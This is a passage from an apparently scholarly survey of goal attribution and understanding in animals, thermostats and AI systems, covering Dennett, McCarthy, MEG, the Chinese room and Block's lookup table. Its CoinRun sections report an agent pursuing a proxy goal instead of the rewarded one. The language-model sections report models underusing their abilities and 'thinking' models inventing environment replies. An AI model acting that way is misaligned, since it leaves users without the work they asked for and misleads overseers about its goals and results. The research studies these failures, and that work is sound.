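If these findings are right, different animals can have different combinations of these abilities. Bees map, abstract and copy, apparently without reasoning about causes in this way. Tortoises and stingrays copy, and may do little else on the list. Separate abilities can also contribute to a later one, since planning might draw on causal reasoning, maps, or several of these abilities together. This counts against the view that the abilities beyond learning from reward evolved in a single order, and against the view that each requires the one before it. Godfrey-Smith allows that researchers may yet discover one innovation behind several of these abilities, which would restore part of the single order.

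### How much an animal must do to count as planning

Godfrey-Smith argues that Dennett sets too low a standard for Popperian creatures, the planners in Dennett's tower. His objection extends beyond nausea and vertigo. If any use of information to filter new behaviour is enough, fish qualify, as Dennett accepts, and even classical conditioning would meet the standard. A dog that has learned that a growl comes before a bite will back away, avoiding a dangerous mistake without considering what would happen if it stayed.

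The objection matters because of the claim that every stage works by generating and testing. A planner does this only if something inside it works out the consequences of a possible action and rejects the action if they are bad. Conditioned fear stops the dog from acting without anything in it working out the consequences. If Dennett keeps the low standard, his third floor includes animals that don't test ideas internally at all. If he raises it, the third floor uses the same mechanism as the lower floors, but Godfrey-Smith thinks it is unclear whether any animals besides humans belong there. Some mammals and birds are the most likely candidates.

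The devaluation experiments suggest a standard somewhere between these two. A rat that stops pressing the lever because it no longer wants the food is responding to what that particular action would produce. When rats earn one food by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain, devaluing one food mainly reduces the action that earns it, so the rats haven't just lost interest in the whole box. But they need to look only one step ahead, to a result they have experienced many times. That is less demanding than Taylor's experiment, which required working out what an untried action would do.

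In well-known experiments, ravens, orangutans and bonobos chose a tool and kept it for a task they couldn't yet do, which looks like planning. In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), Johan Lind tested whether associative learning could explain this without any thought of the future. In his model, food has an inborn value, and other things can acquire value by leading to food. A raven that has used a tool to get food will therefore choose the tool for the value it already has. Lind simulated the raven experiments and one of the ape experiments, and the model reproduced their main patterns. He concluded that associative learning can't be ruled out as the explanation.

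This conclusion doesn't show that ravens can't plan. In *Simple minds*, Heyes criticises both researchers who fail to consider associative learning as an explanation of complex behaviour and those who assume that it automatically beats more cognitive explanations. The issue matters for Dennett. In his reply to Clatterbuck, he attributes to Skinner the view that conditioning goes "all the way up", and says that he himself wants to keep evolution gradual while still marking plateaus. If learned values explain the ravens' choices, those choices provide no evidence for a separate plateau of planning.

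A devaluation test might help to show why a raven chooses the tool. Experimenters could put the raven off the food it would later get with the tool, without letting it use the tool in the meantime. If the raven had been choosing the tool to get that food, it should lose interest in the tool straight away. If the tool had acquired a value of its own, as in Lind's model, the raven should keep choosing it until using it had led to the food it now disliked.

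## Thermostats and simulated mice: measuring goals from behaviour

A thermostat has no appetite, but people still say that it wants the room warmer. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued that such remarks are legitimate. The thermostat in his example turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves it as it is. McCarthy credits it with one goal, that the room should be all right, and with three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He doesn't credit it with beliefs about anything else, including whether the heat is on. In his view, it also doesn't have to understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of that phrase belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

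McCarthy made the claim partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. He admitted that it is of little use to anyone studying a single thermostat, whose workings are easy to follow. It is more useful for thermostats as a class, since they measure temperature in different ways but all fit the same description. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* also describes a fault in McCarthy's house. When it got too hot upstairs, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace's thermostat was wrong about the water. In fact, a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

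### Whether this makes belief trivial

John Searle thought McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs was absurd. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints his story of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had and getting the list of three in reply. Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, brains, and programs* that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise must be false. The claim also risks being empty, because if almost anything that responds to its surroundings has beliefs, we learn very little about a person from being told that she has them.

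McCarthy replied that he had never meant to include all machinery. His criteria favour the description with the fewest beliefs that still accounts for what a system does, so a stone, which does nothing, gets none. Complexity isn't the deciding factor, since a car is far more complex than a thermostat, but it is hard to name anything a car believes.

Dennett's essay *True Believers* (1981) gives a similar answer with a clearer test. The intentional stance, which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires, is justified only where simpler descriptions predict worse. Someone could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes it is already there, but nobody needs those attributions to predict that it will stay put. The thermostat is a borderline case by this test. Dennett also points out that the same mechanism, connected to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the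 speed of a train, so its inner states are too loosely connected to the world to be about rooms in particular.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter condition, that attributing a goal must unify cases that no single mechanism explains. An animal may look for food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but saying that the animal wants food unifies them. One mechanism explains everything a particular thermostat does, so its "goal" is redundant under this condition. McCarthy's remark about the whole class of thermostats is harder to dismiss, because thermostats have no mechanism in common.

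This would not satisfy Searle, who could accept that a description is useful and still deny that it is true. But it answers the worry that such descriptions are empty, provided that someone can say how much better a description must predict behaviour than its rivals do.

### Agent or device

*The Intentional Stance* (2014), a blog essay on Dennett, objects that the lectern argument assumes an observer who doesn't already see purposes in everything. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) accept that the answer depends on the observer and build that dependence into a calculation.

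They describe any system in two ways. As a device, it follows a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. As an agent, it picks whatever action best serves some function, such as getting to a certain place. If the observer considers the two equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and D is its probability averaged over all the device rules. Both averages give more weight to goals or rules that the observer initially thought more plausible, for example because they are simpler.

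The formula makes sense of Dennett's examples. Predicting a falling stone's motion from its wish to reach the ground would also require explaining why its path is parabolic, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. For a thermostat, the rule "if it is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, contains a network that can play well without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device takes an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. A system can therefore count as an agent on this definition without planning.

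Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could use only what was in the cell ahead and which way the triangle had last moved. That gives 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion different rules. Each agent had the goal of reaching one particular balloon and made the best move most of the time.

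In one trial the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The probability of its exact moves was about 1 in 80,000 under the agent description and 1 in 77 million under the device description. Putting these into the formula gives a 99.9% probability that it was an agent. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. A triangle that took an inefficient route to the blue balloon, using 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach.

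These lopsided odds depend heavily on the observer's assumptions. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, but the observer had no option to classify it as an agent that wanted to avoid walls, because that was not among the four goals. In another trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then went to a different one. The odds were about a trillion to one that it was a device if the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, but about 700 trillion to one that it was an agent if the observer allowed for such changes.

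Considering every possible goal and rule wouldn't remove the problem. Some device rules calculate the best move towards a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device, at slightly greater length. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for the time they take to compute. Because agents' planning time would then go unpenalised, almost anything might look like an agent, so the researchers also suggest a penalty for agents. Both penalties are sensible, but whoever chooses them is guided by which systems ought to count as agents, so the resulting classifications can't independently confirm that the boundary is in the right place.

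### The mouse and the cheese

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also start from Dennett but leave out the comparison with devices. They measure how much better than chance one can predict a behaviour by supposing that it serves a given utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how good it is. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

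A perfect optimiser would be a bad model of a clumsy agent. So for every level of success that is possible, the team takes the most random behaviour that achieves it, which builds in as few extra assumptions as possible. This produces a family of models, ordered by a number β that says how reliably the agent picks the better option. For a single choice among n options,

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of log P_β(choice | situation) − log(1/n)

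The first term is how well the model predicts what the agent does, and the second is how well a blind guess would do. For a series of choices, the differences are added up.

In the paper's running example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row with cheese to its left or right, equally often. It can tell which side the cheese is on, and it moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, so the model is

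P_β(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

The best fit is β = log 2, which gives a probability of 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. The scores measure evidence, so ten choices by the 80% mouse add up to 1.9, which typically means odds of about seven to one in favour of the cheese-seeking model over random movement. A mouse that moved away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because steady avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for an outcome it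 can't affect.

MEG compares a goal only with chance, which is its biggest departure from Dennett. A thermostat that always switched the heat the right way would get the full 0.69 for every decision, even though a one-line rule predicts its behaviour equally well. A high score therefore doesn't show that the goal explains the behaviour better than a simpler description would, which is the comparison Orseau and colleagues set out to test.

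The score also depends on which outcomes the investigator thought to list. If the list includes the system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, since one can always invent a utility function that rewards doing exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model against the text it writes wouldn't be very insightful. If the list leaves out what the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. They recommend treating a low score as a lack of evidence for goals, since the system may still have them.

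MEG also can't always distinguish what a mouse wants for its own sake from an intermediate step towards it. If the mouse can affect whether it eats only through where it ends up, it must score at least as high for ending up there as for eating, even if eating is all it wants for its own sake. The investigator must also be able to run other behaviours in the same environment, so recordings alone aren't enough, and the calculation may be infeasible for large systems.

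One of the team's experiments shows that a measure of this kind can give a wrong goal a higher score than the true one. The researchers measured the best possible behaviour for reaching any goal square at the edge of a cliff, as they increased the number of goal squares from one to four. The score for the true goal fell, because hitting a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming. When the algorithm instead searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed high. The behaviour always led to the nearest goal squares, so the narrower goal of reaching only those squares explained it better than the goal the researchers had optimised it for.

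### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game that researchers at OpenAI built to test how well artificial players cope with levels they haven't seen. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right. The character dies if it hits an obstacle, and the only reward is for collecting the coin.

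Lauro Langosco and colleagues used the game for a different purpose in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent on levels with the coin in its usual place, against the wall at the right-hand end, and it learned to get there competently. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

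During training, the goals "get the coin" and "get to the end" led to the same moves on every level, so any measure based on that behaviour, including MEG, must give them the same score. The reward didn't distinguish them either. It was given only for the coin, but the agent collected it whichever goal it was pursuing. Philosophers say that behaviour underdetermines goals, meaning that several different goals fit everything the system has done.

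McCarthy had expected such ties to be rare. He compared attributing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two very different solutions unless the message is very short. Even 100,000 CoinRun training levels are like a very short message, because they never vary the coin's position, which would distinguish the two possible goals. Moving the coin supplies the missing information, as devaluing a food does in experiments with rats.

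The new test does not show which goal the agent has. An agent that runs past the coin could be trying to reach the end, reach the wall or keep going right, and further levels would be needed to separate these possibilities. It may also have no goal at all, since an agent following a rule such as "go right and jump over things" would be a device in the sense of Orseau and colleagues. Langosco and colleagues did distinguish the agent's mistake from incompetence. An agent that dies or gets stuck has failed to carry out any plan, whereas this one crossed the whole level skilfully and missed the coin.

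The ambiguity in CoinRun is also milder than the kind Dennett means when he says that no deeper fact settles what someone believes. There was already a fact about what the agent would do if the coin were moved, but observers hadn't yet tested it. An interpretationist can count what a system would do in other circumstances as part of the relevant pattern of behaviour, which rules out many goals that fit what it has actually done. Dennett's kind of ambiguity arises only if two goals still fit equally well after all such tests.

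Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and their agent also typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. But when they scattered the training coins over the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were. Langosco's team had also found that the mistake became less common as the coin's position varied in more of the training levels.

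*CoinRun* (2023) measured how often a normally trained agent still got the coin when it was placed at random. The agent got it in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The researchers thought the difference might come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and mostly picked it up because it was on the way. All of these agents were small networks that played a single game, and much more capable systems have since replaced them. However, the ambiguity comes from the training levels, so a larger network trained on the same levels would face it too.

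### Goals in the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from such problems that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples are weaker than others. In one, MacDermott's mouse is in a grid with no cheese, where wandering about is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They say that any agent then counts as pursuing anything beyond its influence. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, the mouse's MEG score is zero, which means that its movements are no evidence that it wants cheese. That seems right. In another, they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. If every choice leads to the same outcome, the score should again be zero, though they are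 right that this depends on how the investigator describes the outcomes.

Their point about how specifically to define a goal is much better. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. It might or might not accept cream cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or have it for later. For any goal, one can state a slightly more specific one, and telling each pair apart would require definitions far more precise than anyone has.

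Adding a second mouse makes goals harder to infer from behaviour. If both mice want the same cheese and each can respond to the other, moving away from the cheese is evidence against wanting it only if the move isn't a bluff. The causal diagrams that MacDermott's team uses assume a single agent whose surroundings don't respond strategically. Methods for several agents exist, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

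An alternative is to look inside the system. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, define goal-directed behaviour by comparing how likely it is to arise when a reward is chosen at random and pursued almost optimally with how likely it is to arise when the behaviour itself is chosen at random. They think the clearest cases come from sparse rewards, which only a few situations provide, because the agent then has to look far ahead. They extended the idea to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, by training some copies on a single random word-piece of each text and others on all of it. A classifier could tell from a copy's internal activity which training it had received, even when a different set of mathematics problems had been used. Sparse training therefore leaves a trace, but whether that trace has anything to do with pursuing goals depends on accepting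 their definition.

Rajcic and Søgaard tried a more direct approach. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then tested whether classifiers could tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that systems can realise the same goal in so many ways that nothing inside them identifies it. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that these classifiers couldn't identify the goal from the weights. A network's internal activity while it works on a problem may be easier to interpret.

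The best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is that a score is relative to a list of outcomes and a model of behaviour, but that this doesn't make it arbitrary. Once an investigator has chosen the list, the behaviour determines the score, and the highest-scoring description yields predictions about new situations that can turn out false. Anyone who gave the CoinRun agent a high score for wanting coins would have discovered the mistake as soon as the coin moved. The problem of grain doesn't show that goals are unreal either, since a person can want a cup of tea without caring which cup she gets.

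Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to treating the measures as useful tools, as long as researchers state the assumptions openly. They would prefer to study systems in realistic simulations with many agents, looking for features such as persistence without attributing mental states. But researchers can't identify persistence without saying what the system is persisting in, which brings back the question of which goal it has.

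### Scores for language models

A failure to reach a goal may mean that a system isn't pursuing it, or only that it isn't good enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

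Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Towers built from random pairs average 15 cm. The model can measure blocks well enough to average 17 cm, but its towers average 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. A weak model that uses its full ability scores 1, even if its towers are shorter than those of a strong model that uses little of its ability.

To find out what a model could do, the team tested each part of the task separately. In the tower task, the model could measure blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement contained random error. The team first asked it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by someone who made errors as large as the model's and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes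 with actions that went wrong or irrelevant Wikipedia passages to distract it.

The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, and most scored below the maximum. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. The length of the text the models had to process didn't explain the drop.

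The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. The order was similar, with some exceptions, when the team looked at how many times a model measured a single block, or how readily it rebuilt a fallen tower. This is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting feature of a model. The companies have since released far more capable models, so these scores are out of date. The study also left out "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, because they often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

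Everitt and colleagues describe the results in terms of motivation, and tested this by adding remarks to the instructions. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The second remark is a little like devaluing a rat's food. But a model trained on human writing might try less hard after such a remark because people in its training text do, so the comparison is weak evidence.

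A low score has several possible explanations. The model may not have seen how the parts of the task fit together, although the team's reading of the transcripts suggests this was rare. It may also have been pursuing something else. Companies often train models to keep answers short or to finish promptly, and either aim would make a tenth measurement less likely. High persistence is ambiguous too. Some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same measurement, and a count doesn't distinguish that from careful work, just as counting a rat's lever presses doesn't show whether it is acting from habit or because it wants food.

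The score also covers only the goal given in the prompt. A model could get full marks by pursuing whatever goal it is given, even if it has no stable preferences of its own.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the lesson of CoinRun to a language model agent. The researchers first tested the agent's abilities, then altered its environment in controlled ways. Changes that left the task equally hard made little difference to its performance, and it coped with tasks where it had to achieve one thing to achieve another. It did worse as the task got harder, and it was swayed by cues that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task. Without those cues, the tests would have made its pursuit of the goal look more reliable than it was. The researchers also used probes, small classifiers trained to read features of the task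 from the network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned about its next step.

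## The Chinese room and the lookup table: can behaviour show understanding?

Moving the coin was enough to show that the CoinRun agent wasn't pursuing it. Understanding may be harder to test. In two thought experiments, from 1980 and 1981, philosophers described machines that could hold a perfect conversation but, they argued, would understand nothing.

### The man in the room

Searle directed his argument at what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but a reader knows that he didn't, and the program could give that kind of answer.

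Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English that identify symbols only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand back. He does not know that the batches contain background knowledge about restaurants, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He answers questions in English just as well, but he understands what those questions and answers mean.

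In outline, the argument runs:

1. The man does everything the program requires, and his answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's.
2. He doesn't understand Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant to understanding that he lacks.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The argument doesn't depend on how Schank's program works. If it succeeds, it also applies to a modern language model, since in principle a person could do the model's arithmetic by hand. Searle argues that a program handles symbols by their form (syntax), which doesn't give them any meaning (semantics). He accepts that machines can think, because he counts the brain as a machine, but he denies that anything could think just because it runs a certain program.

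### Whether the whole room understands

Defenders of the systems reply reject the third premise. They say the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. Everything in the system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

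This answer assumes that a part of a person can't understand something that the person doesn't. But parts often have properties that the whole lacks. A hand can weigh less than a kilogram, for example, while its owner weighs far more. Understanding may differ from weight in this respect, but Searle needs a reason to think so. He points out that the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. But that describes what the man knows about the squiggles, and defenders of the systems reply already agree that he knows nothing more.

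Searle also complains that the reply makes understanding far too common, since at some level of description his stomach processes information too. His opponents can answer that a stomach doesn't respond sensibly to questions about a story. His better point is that they have given no independent reason to think the system understands. They rely on its having the right program and giving the right answers, but the dispute is about whether that is enough. So the thought experiment shows that good answers don't prove understanding, but it leaves open whether a program could produce it.

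The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of reference, on which the word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers because of some causal link to them. Searle notes that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and just follows the rules as before.

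His answer has the same weakness as before, because the man's ignorance doesn't settle what the robot understands. If the robot has learned to use certain inner states to find hamburgers, teleosemantics gives a reason to say that those states are about hamburgers, whatever the man thinks. Searle agrees that people would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a human if they knew nothing more about it, but he would withdraw the attribution on learning that it ran on a formal program.

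Searle thinks understanding depends on the brain's causal powers. If a man turned valves in a system of water pipes to copy the pattern of firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, Searle thinks the system would understand nothing because it would lack those powers. But he doesn't identify them, and he allows that Martians made of different stuff might have them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his wider target as functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles and not by the material that plays those roles. The water pipes are unlikely to persuade functionalists, who will say that if the pipes reproduce all the relevant causal roles, they also reproduce the understanding.

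### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) made a narrower claim that is easier to defend. He argued that at least one way of producing perfect conversation involves no intelligence, meaning no thought or reason at all. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. That definition is based on Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages.

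Block imagines that a large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation between two parties in which at least one party's remarks are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three, and so on until the hour is up. Every reply is sensible, but Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

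The number of entries is easy to estimate. Block uses the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, so the number of conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block also describes a smaller version that stores only one reply to each remark the judge might make at each point. If the judge contributes 50 of the 100 sentences, it needs about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, replies.

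### What the table shows about inner processes

Block uses a chess example to argue that the inner process can matter even when behaviour is faultless. Jones plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves and playing them against the other. Anyone who discovers this will stop thinking of him as a genius, even though none of his moves has changed. Similarly, the machine's replies could be as good as an intelligent person's, so if only the person is intelligent, the difference must lie in how each produces them.

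Block allows that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even if those methods didn't resemble human ones. His view therefore doesn't imply that every machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. Dennett made a similar distinction with *Spamlet*, when he gave the robot credit for a play it had searched for but not for one already in its memory.

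The lookup table is an awkward case for interpretationists because by far the easiest way to predict its replies is to treat it as Aunt Bertha, with all her beliefs and opinions. Interpretationists can either accept that the table has those beliefs, which is implausible, or add a condition about how a system produces its behaviour, which moves them closer to representationalism. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the table's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence, which would avoid this choice.

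Block answers complaints about the machine's size by saying that it only has to be logically possible. He imagines a region of space where matter is infinitely divisible, so that workers the size of electrons could make the recordings. This is a fair argument against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, because a single possible machine with that capacity but no intelligence refutes the definition.

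The table's size matters much more when we want to know what a real system is doing. A language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 16 trillion bits, a vanishingly small fraction of what the table would need. If it can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, it must work out most of its replies from something far more compact than a list of conversations. Millière and Buckner note that language models memorise some of their training text but also produce text that isn't in it, and that their capacity to memorise is limited. So in a real system, varied and successful behaviour is evidence about the inner process, though it doesn't prove that the system understands. Block rightly observes that anyone who adds a requirement to avoid enormous searches has conceded that the inner process matters, but we can still use behaviour to learn about that process.

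But a compact program isn't necessarily intelligent. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist. It looked for words such as "father" and replied with a stock question, or turned "you" into "I" and repeated the user's remark. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block suggests that a much smaller table combined with tricks like these might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. So in practice, shortcuts are a more serious worry for behavioural tests than giant tables are.

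### The octopus and the bear

Even if a language model works out its replies rather than looking them up, it may not understand what they mean. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and talk through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It can manage small talk, but when a bear chases the islander and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no experience of bears or sticks.

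Modern chat assistants can give advice about bears because people have written a great deal about them, but the main argument doesn't depend on the octopus's failure. Bender and Koller hold that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, because text doesn't contain the connection between words and the things they refer to. This is a version of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the grounding problem in 1990. Someone who tried to learn a first language from a dictionary would find every word explained by other words and never learn what any of them refer to.

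One reply is that speakers get much of this connection from their community. Someone who has heard of Thales only in conversation, and whose beliefs about him are all false, can still talk about him, because a chain of speakers leads back to Thales. Millière and Buckner report that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models, which learn names from texts by people in such chains. The philosopher Saul Kripke, who developed the idea, required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some philosophers think the model's design can replace the intention, and others think mechanical repetition is enough. Neither view easily explains how a model could name something new, such as part of a picture it has just made out of typed characters.

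Even if this reply succeeds, it shows only that a model's sentences have meaning. The answers from Searle's room are meaningful Chinese sentences too, but the man who hands them out doesn't understand them.

A second reply appeals to the relations between concepts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither refers to a clear object in the world. They think such words get their meaning from their connections with other concepts, and that a model can learn these connections from text because people use them when they write. Goldstein and Levinstein cite studies in which models' inner states for colours and directions relate to one another as the colours and directions themselves do.

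A matching structure can still leave open what the states are about. If north, east, south and west all moved round by a quarter turn, the relations among them would stay the same. Learning that the sun rises in the east would settle which is which, but only for a system that already knew what "sun" and "rises" were about. In Block's own version of this theory, concepts must connect perception with action. This reply still offers more than the first, because grasping how things are related is a large part of understanding them.

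Many models now also train on images, sound and video. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, explain that these models convert such data into tokens, the same kind of units they divide text into. For anyone who thinks grounding requires a causal link to things as well as words, this training is a real advance on the octopus's situation. Searle would not be persuaded, because he had already imagined a camera whose signals reached the man in the room as more symbols.

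### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Arguments about perfect conversation are of limited help with existing systems, which make mistakes. A teacher can usually find out whether a student understands haiku by asking a few questions, and companies often test language models with the same exams that people take. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) questions whether these exams can show that a model understands.

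They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that sorts every relevant example into valid or invalid, with *f*\* as the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a good question exposes the mistake. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, *S*, that no person could answer correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if

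*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, but *f* ≠ *f*\*

A language model can answer exam questions about a concept correctly and still misunderstand the concept. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme.

The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For those concepts, the researchers then tested whether a model could recognise examples, produce new ones under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. In a separate test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged which it was.

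A coin toss would get half the recognition questions right, so the team doubled the error rate on that task. The published figure of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 28% of the answers wrong. The team didn't double the rates for producing and editing examples, where the models failed 40% of the time. The table gives the undoubled error rates.

| Model | Recognising examples | Producing examples | Editing examples | Judging its own examples |
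|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts are incoherent as well as mistaken. This fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which misjudged nearly a third of their own examples, but not DeepSeek-R1, which almost always agreed with itself but failed more than half of the editing tasks. DeepSeek-R1 may have had a consistent but wrong idea of some concepts, or it may have understood them and been bad at editing.

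### How much the failures show

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study didn't test any people. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so the claim that no human would give such a combination of answers needs evidence. The post also accuses the team of inflating its figures by doubling them, but it wrongly halves all three rates, when only the recognition rate had been doubled. Its author still thinks people would probably do better than the models.

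Mancoridis and colleagues recognised that defining a concept might be too easy a test of understanding. When they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with the concept, its success on further examples improved only modestly. This result supports their claim better than the definitions alone, because a student who could define a concept and apply it several times would normally understand it.

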